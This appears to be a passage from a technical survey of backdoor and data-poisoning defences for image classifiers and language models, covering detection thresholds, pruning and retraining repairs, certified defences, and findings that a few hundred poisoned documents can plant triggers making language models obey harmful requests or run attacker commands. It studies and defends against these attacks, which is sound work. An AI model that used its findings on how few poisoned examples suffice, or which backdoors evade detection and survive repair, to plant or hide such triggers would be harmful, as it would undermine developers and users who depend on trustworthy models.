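These methods were slower to reach text, where a defender cannot blend two inputs or brighten one. Gao and colleagues suggested replacing random words instead, since the trigger would usually survive. The Mahalanobis score can be used on text unchanged, because a language model also turns its input into a feature vector. Xian and colleagues tested it on BERT, a language model from 2018, with two attacks on classifiers of film reviews. On short reviews it beat STRIP, but two simpler feature-based scores did better against one of the attacks. On longer reviews it beat all three. These classifiers only choose between "positive" and "negative", so the results are weak evidence about models that write text. *DUP* (2025) still describes limited sensitivity as a basic weakness of existing defences for language models.

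Several later papers keep the conformal threshold and change the score. *RPP* (2026) applies this threshold when some classes have far more examples than others. *CBD* (2023) had already used conformal prediction to check whole models for backdoors before deployment.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) deals with training data made up of image-caption pairs. It notes that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs can overlap substantially, in which case no threshold can fully separate them. Its method picks out the most clearly poisoned pairs and uses them as a reference group for judging the doubtful ones. In principle, a poisoned reference group could limit misses, as a clean one limits false alarms, but only if it were typical of all poisoned examples, and this method selects the most obvious ones.

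*IDEA* (November 2026), the newest of these papers, concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its detector checks every step and marks the part of the screen that seems to contain the trigger. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave a conformal threshold to every competing method, including STRIP, SCALE-UP and the amplified model.

Checking every step of a task makes false alarms a bigger problem than they are in image classification. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a harmless task of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one. To keep the chance for the whole task at 5%, the defender would have to lower the rate per step to about 0.26%. The simple rank rule requires at least 390 clean examples to reach that rate, and the lower rate makes the detector more likely to miss a triggered input at every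 step.

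## Removing a backdoor by pruning and retraining

Repair changes the model, either by removing some of its units or by training it further on clean data, whereas an input detector has to check every input for as long as the model is in use. The repaired model stays accurate on clean inputs only if it can do its real task without the parts that produce the backdoor.

### Spare capacity to memorise

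Manoj and Blum give a reason to expect such parts in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They start from a type of model, such as all linear classifiers, and a correct classifier h* of that type. The memorisation capacity is the number of unrelated things that a model of this type could learn on top of h*. More precisely, it is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for any choice of one label per set, some classifier of this type gives every input in each set that set's label and still agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

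For backdoors, the relevant sets are triggered inputs from outside the target class. If the capacity for these sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists against any learner that minimises its training errors. If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet Manoj and Blum's definition of success. A capacity of k allows k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

The linear case shows where the spare capacity comes from. If clean data lie in an s-dimensional part of a d-dimensional space, the memorisation capacity is at least d − s. Consider digit images of 784 pixels in which 60 pixels are always dark. The clean images use at most 724 dimensions, so the capacity is at least 60:

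1. Start with the correct weights w*, which put no weight on the dark pixels.
2. Let trigger i brighten dark pixel i by α, and add a weight cᵢ on that pixel.
3. A clean image x is dark there, so its output is still w*ᵀx.
4. A triggered image has the output w*ᵀx + αcᵢ. If α|cᵢ| is larger than any clean output, the sign of cᵢ alone decides the label.

Setting cᵢ back to zero removes the backdoor and changes no clean prediction. Pruning tries to do the same in a network.

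Flexible models can have spare capacity even when clean data leave no direction unused. Manoj and Blum give the example of a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch between two labels at most d times, when the true rule needs only s switches. Each exception to the true rule uses two switches, one into the wrong label and one back, so the spare capacity is at least (d − s)/2 exceptions, rounded down. With 20 switches available and 4 needed, the classifier can fit at least 8 exceptions. A defender who limited the classifier to 4 switches would leave none spare.

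Under this strict definition, the poisoned classifier must match h* on practically all clean data. A linear classifier has a capacity of zero when clean data fill a solid convex region. But the bell-shaped clusters in the earlier linear example also fill the whole space, and a backdoor there succeeded up to 76% of the time with only a small loss of clean accuracy. A capacity of zero therefore does not protect against an attacker who accepts a few extra errors. The theorems also prove only that a clean classifier of the same type exists, not that a network keeps the backdoor in units that a defender could find and delete.

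### Three rules for choosing what to prune

**Fine-pruning** is the oldest of the three rules. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, two of whom had worked on BadNets, proposed it in 2018:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove units one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount.
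3. Train the remaining network briefly on clean images.

The rule depends on the trigger working through units that are inactive on clean images, like the groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network. Step 3 alone would hardly affect such units, because a unit that outputs zero on every clean image receives no gradient from clean training and keeps the weights it learned from the attacker's data. Pruning alone fails when the trigger shares units with ordinary features, but step 3 can help in that case. In their best original test, Liu and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points.

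**Adversarial neuron pruning**, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, looks for units that are easy to provoke:

1. Give every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, starting at 1.
2. Search for the small relative changes to the neurons' weights and biases that raise the loss on clean images most.
3. Adjust the masks to reduce a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under these changes.
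4. Repeat, then remove the neurons whose masks have fallen below a threshold.

A neuron that receives a signal of 0.9 from a clean image and has a bias of −1 outputs zero, because the total is negative. If its weights grow by 40% and its bias shrinks by 40%, the total becomes 1.26 − 0.6 = 0.66 and the neuron fires without any trigger. Wu and Wang observed that backdoored networks under such changes tend to classify clean images as the target class. Their rule therefore relies on backdoor neurons being close to firing on clean inputs. A neuron whose signal from clean images is exactly zero would still output zero under any such change, so the rule could miss it, although fine-pruning would remove it. In Wu and Wang's tests, clean images amounting to 1% of the training set were enough to remove backdoors without an obvious loss of accuracy.

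**Channel Lipschitz pruning** needs no data at all. Zheng and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for convolutional networks, in which each layer consists of channels that each look for one pattern. A channel's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

1. For each channel, calculate an upper limit on this constant from the largest singular value of the channel's weights, including the scaling by batch normalisation.
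2. In each layer, calculate the mean and standard deviation of these limits.
3. Remove every channel whose limit exceeds the mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

The gain from the image to a channel is at most the gain of all the earlier layers multiplied by the channel's own gain. Channels in the same layer share the earlier layers, so it is enough to compare the limits on their own gains. The rule assumes that the trigger is small and the network has to amplify it. If a trigger of length 0.5 has to change a class score by 10, the gain along its path must be at least 20, whereas a trigger of length 10 needs a gain of only 1. The gradient penalty discourages the same sensitivity, but during training.

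The rule also works only if the backdoor is concentrated in few channels. If a fraction p of a layer's channels share the same high limit and the rest share the same low limit, the high limits lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean. A threshold of three standard deviations can therefore flag those channels only if p is below 10%. The rule would miss a backdoor that used eight of 64 channels (12.5%) equally.

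Newer methods often prepare the network before pruning it. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* first trains the model to widen the gap between the backdoor class's score and those of the other classes, then removes the channels associated with the backdoor, using only 0.1% clean data. It also targets backdoors that stay dormant until someone performs a particular operation on the model, which inspections before that point don't detect.

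### Retraining compared with pruning

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) compared several repairs, stopping each one when clean accuracy had dropped by two percentage points. They counted a model as repaired if the attack success rate was then at most 5%. They tuned each method in a way a real defender could, by planting a BadNets backdoor of their own and choosing the settings that removed it best.

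Their own method, based on a technique called pivotal tuning, keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and trains a second copy on clean images to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × similarity of the feature spaces + λ₂ × distance between the weights

The similarity term compares the directions between the average feature vectors of the classes in the two copies, and training pushes these directions towards right angles. Training also pushes the class averages within the new copy apart. The classification loss moves the features of clean images to match, but the sample contains no triggered images, so the trigger's features don't move with them. This should break the link between the trigger and the target class. The last term keeps the weights close to their old values, because Lukas and Kerschbaum expect a clean model to exist near the poisoned one when the attacker could influence only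 the data.

The table shows the attack success rate for four attacks on CIFAR-10. The first attack used 50 poisoned images with false labels, and the other three used 500 with correct labels. Pivotal tuning used 1% of the training set as clean data.

| Trigger | Before repair | Fine-pruning, 1% clean data | Fine-pruning, 5% | Weight decay, 1% | Weight decay, 5% | Pivotal tuning, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
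| Patch | 100% | 69% | 60% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| Adversarial pattern | 98% | 95% | 95% | 64% | 13% | 1% |
| Reflection | 38% | 29% | 38% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| Warp | 29% | 14% | 16% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

Fine-pruning did little to remove the backdoor, and using five times as much clean data did not help. Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay did much better, probably because weight decay shrinks all the weights at every step, even those of idle units that get no gradient from clean images. Against two attacks designed to evade detection, fine-pruning left the attack success rate at 100%, while pivotal tuning reduced it to zero.

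These figures come from one run per attack, and the limit of two percentage points may suit some methods better than others. Pivotal tuning also needed 2.5% clean data (about 31,000 images) to repair all six ImageNet models. With 1%, the patch attack still succeeded 20% of the time.

Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense, a repair method from 2025, also works on the positions of the classes in feature space. It computes each class's average feature vector, or prototype, and adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises movement in the direction the trigger pushes inputs. It assumes that the trigger moves inputs in roughly the same direction whatever their original class, which is the feature-space version of the constant shift αv.

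### Attacks that are hard to detect and attacks that are hard to remove

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that poisoning more examples makes a backdoor harder to repair but easier to detect. To measure detection, they trained backdoored and clean networks, searched each one for a trigger, and compared how suspicious the networks looked.

| Patch attack | Poisoned images | Share of the dataset | Attack success | Detection AUROC |
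|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 5 | 0.01% | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 20 | 0.04% | 99% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 1.5% | 60% | 81% |
| ImageNet, false labels | 100 | 0.008% | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet, false labels | 4,000 | 0.3% | 93% | 96% |

On ImageNet, an attacker had only a narrow range in which a backdoor would work without a defender noticing it. On CIFAR-10, five images produced a fairly reliable backdoor, and the detector could barely distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

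Repair lowered clean accuracy slightly more when more images were poisoned. Removing a patch backdoor created with 10 poisoned CIFAR-10 images lowered it by about one percentage point, and removing one created with 2,000 lowered it by nearly two. With correct labels on ImageNet, the repair failed against the attack with the most poisoned images and worked against the two with fewer.

The trade-off is therefore real but weaker on CIFAR-10 than the argument implies. Detection hardly improved once the attack worked nearly every time, so using 2,000 poisoned images instead of 20 made the backdoor only slightly easier for this detector to find. The increase would be riskier against a defender who also filters the training data, since spectral filters usually find a larger group of poisoned examples more easily. Lukas and Kerschbaum varied only the number of poisoned examples, not the trigger's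 strength.

The trade-off also depends on the attacker's access and on the model. An attacker who controls training could keep a success rate of at least 75% after repair while holding the detection AUROC to at most 66%. CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, was easier to recognise as backdoored than a small ResNet but harder to repair. A full repair sometimes lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. Discarding such a model may be better for a developer than repairing it.

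### What the common tests add

Most defence papers use different attacks, networks and values of ρ, so their results are hard to compare. BackdoorBench (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attacks against nine defences, including the pruning methods from 2018 and 2021, on four datasets and five networks. It used five values of ρ from 0.1% to 10%, for a total of 8,000 combinations, including those without a defence.

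For some defences, the attack success rate after the defence fell as ρ rose, because having more poisoned examples made them easier to tell apart from clean ones. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested anti-backdoor learning. Testing a defence only at a high ρ, such as 10%, can therefore make it look safer than it is.

In 2025, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments testing 16 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used four networks, including a vision transformer, which is structured differently from the usual convolutional image networks. Good results on easy datasets often did not carry over to harder ones.

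Their survey also found that papers almost never report running time, memory use or the computation required, and seldom report what a defence does to a model that had no backdoor. A developer who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution will mostly repair clean ones, so the loss of accuracy on clean models may matter more than the success rate on backdoored ones. Papers also rarely test defences against an attacker who knows about them. About 80% of the papers come with source code, so other researchers can fill at least some of these gaps.

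Fine-pruning is one of the three methods most often used as baselines for new defences. It had little effect in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, so outperforming it is weak evidence that a new repair works.

### Repairing language models

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), an article by Antipov (2026) on the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three methods researchers have found for disabling hidden commands in language models before anybody activates them. One projects harmful directions out of a model's add-on weights and reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%. Another adds several specialised blocks during fine-tuning and steers the backdoor into one of them, which the developer then switches off. With this method, the rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests on four families of models.

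The remaining method is for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour and has no clean copy of the model. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) first tried to find where the backdoor is. They poisoned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model with seven billion weights, and undid the resulting weight changes in one part at a time. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention module, which moves information between words, and an MLP module, which processes each word's information separately.

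- Undoing all the changes to the attention modules left the backdoor working.
- Undoing all the changes to the MLP modules removed it.
- Undoing the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks was not enough. If the attention changes went too, four to six blocks sufficed.
- Moving the MLP changes from one block to another did not stop the backdoor.

The model thus held many copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, and the attention modules amplified the trigger's signal. This is bad news for any rule that expects a few suspicious units in one layer. The repair therefore compares whole families of backdoors:

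1. Invent several pairs of triggers and harmful behaviours.
2. For each pair, train two copies of the suspect model, one on clean data with poisoned examples added and one on the clean data alone.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. The original weights cancel, so the difference shows roughly what the poisoned examples changed.
4. Score each component by how consistently it changes across the pairs, and mark the highest-scoring few in every layer.
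5. Remove or reset these components in the suspect model, then fine-tune it lightly to restore its fluency.

This assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same components as the defender's. Li and Kim report that the method consistently removed backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers, refused harmless requests or inserted malicious code. It worked with access to either the full model or only add-on weights. The article's figures of 0% to 10% are for the other two methods.

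*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on a similar assumption but does not search for components. The defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to answer properly when that trigger appears. If the unknown backdoor shares internal mechanisms with the dummy, this training should weaken both.

A defender who knows the trigger can edit the weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a single direction in the model's internal vectors can represent the backdoor. This is compatible with Li and Kim's finding of many copies, since many blocks can write to the same direction. Deleting the direction also makes the model less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. The paper's method therefore edits the layers one at a time and preserves the part of the backdoor direction that lies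 along the refusal directions. Across six attacks on two model families, it left the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared.

Plain fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors less reliably, especially in the form that takes the least compute, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small addition BA, where B has few columns and A has equally few rows. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, find that training LoRA on clean data is notably ineffective at removing a backdoor from the frozen weights. The additions are too weak, with singular values far below those of W. They also align poorly with the directions of the clean task and still overlap with the directions that respond to the trigger.

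### Whether a repaired model stays repaired

A low attack success rate after repair shows that the trigger no longer works, but traces of the backdoor may remain in the weights. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (November 2026) tested this on LoRA adapters, add-on weights that developers often download from strangers. They repaired backdoored adapters, then trained them on just five poisoned examples.

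The basic repair compares the adapter's output on 12 instructions with and without an added phrase. For each of the 168 adapted weight matrices in the smallest model, it finds the direction u in which these outputs differ most and replaces the adapter's matrix B with (I − uuᵀ)B, which removes the adapter's output along u. The repair took under five seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero.

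Adding a polite ending such as "thank you" instead of the trigger also worked, because an adapter with one dominant direction responds along that direction to almost any added phrase. The method depends on having such a direction, and removing a single direction was not enough on one model whose backdoor was spread more evenly across directions.

The table shows the attack success rate after retraining on the five examples:

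| Starting point | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter after a standard repair | 92–100% | 100% |
| Adapter after Fu and Gao's strongest repair | about 1% | 43% |

The standard repairs included fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, the NEEDLE edit and the projection method from the November news report, which Fu and Gao attribute to Li and Kim. Results from the second epoch are little help in judging these repairs, because five examples are enough to backdoor even a clean model by then. Results from the first epoch do distinguish the repaired models from a clean one. The average loss during that epoch was also only 0.40 for a repaired adapter, compared with 2.27 for a new one, so the repaired adapter already contained much of what was needed for the backdoor.

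Fu and Gao explain the backdoor's quick return with a gradient calculation. For an input z, the gradient of the loss with respect to B is proportional to g(Az)ᵀ, where g is the gradient at the adapter's output. The projection removes u from B but leaves A unchanged, so Az still carries the trigger's signal and the first poisoned example pushes B back along u. This cannot fully explain the return, because a clean adapter trained on poisoned examples would also have a gradient in that direction. The part of the backdoor that survives the repair seems to matter more. Projecting both sides of the weight change once left 55% of its spectral energy (the sum of its squared singular values). When Fu and Gao repeated the projection until only 12% of the adapter's response to the trigger remained, the backdoor no longer returned in the first epoch.

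Their strongest repair removes six directions and replaces them with directions from a clean adapter. The new directions make the poisoned examples harder to fit at first. Removing directions alone cannot do this, because at best it restores the clean base model. The defender needs a trustworthy adapter or a substitute trained on a small amount of harmless data. In a smaller test with the substitute, the backdoor returned 67% of the time after two epochs.

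Several of Fu and Gao's rates come from only 12 test prompts, and their test requires an attacker who can poison the model's training data a second time. It does not show that a repaired backdoor comes back by itself or during clean training. The risk is greatest for developers who repair a downloaded adapter and then keep training it on data from a similarly open source, where five bad examples are easy to miss. They would need to test the model for backdoors after each round of training, not only after the repair.

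## Guarantees based on the number of poisoned examples

Most of the theory so far measures an attack by ρ, the share of the training data that is poisoned. Fu and Gao instead counted the poisoned examples and found that five were enough for an attack to succeed. The choice of measure matters more as datasets grow. An attack that needs a ρ of 0.1% requires 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 but a million poisoned documents in a collection of a billion. Collecting more clean data gives no protection against an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples.

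### A near-constant count in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out which measure matters. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of them trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power well. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that ratio. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest models at the same ratio. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

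The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so ρ fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack.

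Experiments that needed less compute had similar results. When the researchers continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the success of a backdoor that switched its output from English to German depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, for values of ρ from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor's success.

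"Near-constant" is a loose description, because the experiments only place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. It could double from the smallest model to the largest undetected. The backdoors' behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, are also simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further clean training did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

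### When clean data dilute a trigger

Wang and colleagues' theorems assume that the poisoned fraction of the data, ρ, stays fixed as the data grow, so they do not cover a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their upper bound for triggered inputs also contains a factor of 1/ρ, which is about 620,000 for the largest model here. Analysis of a linear model suggests when the number of poisoned examples should matter instead of the fraction.

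Suppose the model trains on one example at a time with squared loss, and clean data never vary along the trigger. A clean example then has a zero in the trigger coordinate and cannot change the weight on it. Each poisoned example does change that weight and removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error on triggered inputs, so the error that remains does not depend on the number of clean examples. If the fraction is 1%, 37% of the error remains after 100 poisoned examples, 8% after 250 and 0.7% after 500.

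If clean data do vary along the trigger, every clean example pulls the weight slightly back towards zero. There are about 1/ρ clean examples between consecutive poisoned examples, so ρ matters again. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase and so does not vary along it, which may be why clean text did not dilute the trigger. This argument is only suggestive, because language models are not linear and weight decay also shrinks weights between poisoned examples.

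The share of corrupted examples, ρ, is still the natural measure of damage to ordinary performance. Halder and colleagues also trained language models on randomly corrupted text, and the increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of ρ.

### Later tests of the count

The first large test on an agent supports the view that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean conversations. They considered a harmful tool call successfully planted if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that rate, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. However, the amount of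 clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether adding clean data reduces the attack's success than Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. An attacker who uses too large a share of poisoned examples also loses the secrecy that makes a backdoor useful. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successful backdoors activated on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 5 of 36 when they did not.

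The required number varies widely with the task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 23 poisoned examples reliably planted a backdoor in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 were enough at 7 billion. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that made an agent run an attacker's command. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' figure, the command appeared on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour and should not serve as a general safety threshold.

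Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were easier to attack. They trained models of three sizes on the same amount of text with a ρ of 0.1%, so the number of poisoned examples was the same for each. With the more effective of two triggers, the success rate over 32 attempts was 13% at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. They measured these rates after later training stages that used only clean data, so a pretraining backdoor can survive those stages.

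Model size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which planted a preference for one answer over another, without a trigger. After instruction tuning, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Later training may overwrite a general preference more easily than a response to a rare phrase.

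Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7, plus correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, this rate rose to 60.5%.

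At first, the network could fit the poisoned examples by learning to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7 and ignoring the patch. The added images ruled this out and left the patch as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express the same idea as a regression with regularisation. If the ordinary content of an example gives a signal three times as strong as the trigger's, then under the smallest weights that fit the poisoned examples alone, 90% of the behaviour comes from the content and 10% from the trigger. Adding clean examples that pair the same content with the ordinary response increases the trigger's share.

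The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and unrelated clean data weakened it in the language model experiments. Neither ρ nor the number of poisoned examples fully describes an attack, because the kind of clean data also matters. A defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Outvoting the poisoned examples

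A certificate avoids having to predict how clean and poisoned data interact. It limits the number of poisoned examples and assumes that each does as much harm as possible. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a certificate by voting:

1. Divide the training data into k parts. A hash, which is a fixed calculation on the example's own content, decides where each example goes. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder.
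2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order of examples and a fixed random seed.
3. Let all k models classify a new input, and choose the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Inserting or removing an example changes only one part, and so at most one model and one vote. For this to hold, the hash must use only the example's own content. If the defender instead assigned examples to parts in order, inserting one could move all the later ones into different parts.

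Let A be the number of votes for the winning class and B the number for the runner-up. The most harmful single change turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. After t changes, the gap is at least A − B − 2t. The prediction is safe if this is positive, or if it is zero and the winner has the lower class number, since ties go to the lower number. The prediction therefore tolerates (A − B)/2 changes, rounded down, if the winner would win a tie, and (A − B − 1)/2, rounded down, if the runner-up would.

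Suppose 1,000 models give 620 votes to "stop", 240 to "speed limit" and 140 to other classes. The gap between the top two is 380 votes, so 190 insertions or removals can at worst leave them tied at 430 each. "Stop" still wins the tie if it has the lower class number. If "speed limit" has the lower number, the certificate covers only 189 changes. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different part. The certificate therefore covers only 95 altered examples, or 94 if "speed limit" wins ties.

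The argument also works in reverse, which matters because a defender usually has only the suspect dataset. If that dataset contains no more poisoned examples than the limit, an ensemble trained on it gives the same answer as one trained on the original data. This also covers inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained without poisoned data, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). If a sticker hides the word "stop", even the ensemble trained on clean data may be wrong, and the certificate then guarantees the same wrong answer.

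Levine and Feizi's original results show how much the guarantee depends on the dataset. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified:

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
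| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |

More parts allow a larger gap, and the limit cannot exceed k/2. But each model then learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. Twenty images per model are enough for handwritten digits, which are easy to classify, but not for photographs.

In 2020, these were the first certificates against attackers who could insert or remove arbitrary examples. The CIFAR-10 figure is still too low for the attacks in the previous section, because nine insertions or removals cover only four altered images, and Lukas and Kerschbaum's patch attack usually worked with five. Levine and Feizi also certified CIFAR-10 against 392 false labels at 89% accuracy, but that version assumes the images are clean, which rules out planted triggers.

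Training takes fairly little computation because each model is trained on little data. Based on the reported times, all 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models about 13 hours. Using the models is more computationally demanding, since every prediction requires running all of them.

With parts of a fixed size, doubling the dataset doubles the number of models. It also doubles the number of changes the defence can tolerate, provided the votes split in the same proportions. More clean data therefore helps this defence, although it did not help the undefended language models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if the best learner needs m examples to classify an input correctly, the largest number of poisoned examples any defence can tolerate in a dataset of n is roughly n/m. If so, partition aggregation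 with that learner is within a constant factor of the optimum. A constant factor can still matter, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example in several models.

To certify a language model against 250 inserted documents, a defender would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Each would be trained on 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to run for every prediction. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) studies certificates for generated text.

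### Bounding every possible training run

A defender may prefer to certify one ordinary model instead of training hundreds. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, do this by tracking an interval for each weight that contains every value the attacker could have caused:

1. Start from the known initial weights, so that every interval has zero width.
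2. For each batch of training examples, calculate upper and lower limits on the gradient each example could produce, with the weights anywhere in their current intervals.
3. Assume that up to n examples in the batch are poisoned in the worst possible way, and widen the intervals to include every resulting update.
4. After training, calculate the range of scores each class could receive for a given input. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class.

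If the attacker can insert anything, the defender must also clip gradients, which caps the influence of each example. Suppose clipping keeps each example's gradient between −1 and 1 for each weight, and 100 of the 10,000 examples in a batch may be altered. Altering an example changes its gradient by at most 2, so altering 100 changes the average gradient by at most 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step widens a weight's interval by up to 0.0004 in either direction. Over 100 steps this adds up to 0.04, not counting the effect of wider intervals loosening the gradient limits in later steps.

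This explains why the method works best with large batches and short training. The intervals also widen as the network gets larger. The calculation assumes the worst poisoned examples for each weight separately, although no single set of examples could be the worst for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues report especially loose bounds for problems with several classes.

The limit n also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. This allows for an attacker who poisons n examples in every batch. But a defender who only knows a limit for the dataset has to assume that all the poisoned examples could fall into the same batch.

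In a comparison on MNIST with false labels, the method never gave a stronger certificate than partition aggregation. Its advantages are that it needs only one model, training usually takes less than twice as long, and the final check can include changes to the test input, which a backdoor certificate requires. On retinal scans, however, allowing a tiny change to each pixel brought certified accuracy below 50% even without poisoned training data. Cleaner training data would not have helped, because the weak point was the model's sensitivity to its input.

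### RPP and the size of the trigger

Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP) sets no limit on the number of poisoned examples. It checks training examples one at a time, and its certificate concerns the trigger strength α. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data just long enough for it to learn any backdoor. The defender then makes three randomly noised copies of each training image. The image's score is the largest change in any class probability, averaged over the copies. A poisoned image should keep its target label despite the noise, so the defender flags images with unusually low scores. As for input detectors, the defender sets a conformal threshold, here using 100 clean images.

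According to the theorem in *RPP*, detection is guaranteed if

α ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p − q) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the target class's probability for the triggered image, and q is an upper limit on that image's score, which the paper estimates using the alarm threshold. p₀ is an upper limit on how often the model puts noisy copies of the trigger-free image in the target class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve; for example, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the target class's probability for a triggered image.

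With σ = 1, p = 0.99, p₀ = 0.1 and a threshold of q = 0.5, the trigger must have a length of at least 1.26. If q falls to 0.001 and the other values stay the same, the required length rises to 3.57. The threshold was about 0.5 on balanced data but about 0.001 when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

The formula gives a minimum trigger length for detection, but it does not guarantee detection above that length. The proof shows that when the trigger is short, noise must greatly reduce the target class's probability, so the score cannot be low. When the trigger is long, the probability can stay high but does not have to. For example, a model might recognise a long trigger only when there is no noise. The score would then be high, and RPP would miss the example even though it satisfies the condition. The paper's detection rates are therefore better evidence for the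 method than its certificate.

In the experiments, the same number of poisoned images produced a higher attack success rate as the classes became more unequal in size. The attacker took images from the small classes and labelled them as the large one. When the large MNIST class is 200 times the size of each of the other nine, those nine have about 30 images each. Eighteen poisoned images are then about 0.3% of the dataset but nearly 7% of the images from the small classes, so there are few correctly labelled images to counteract them.

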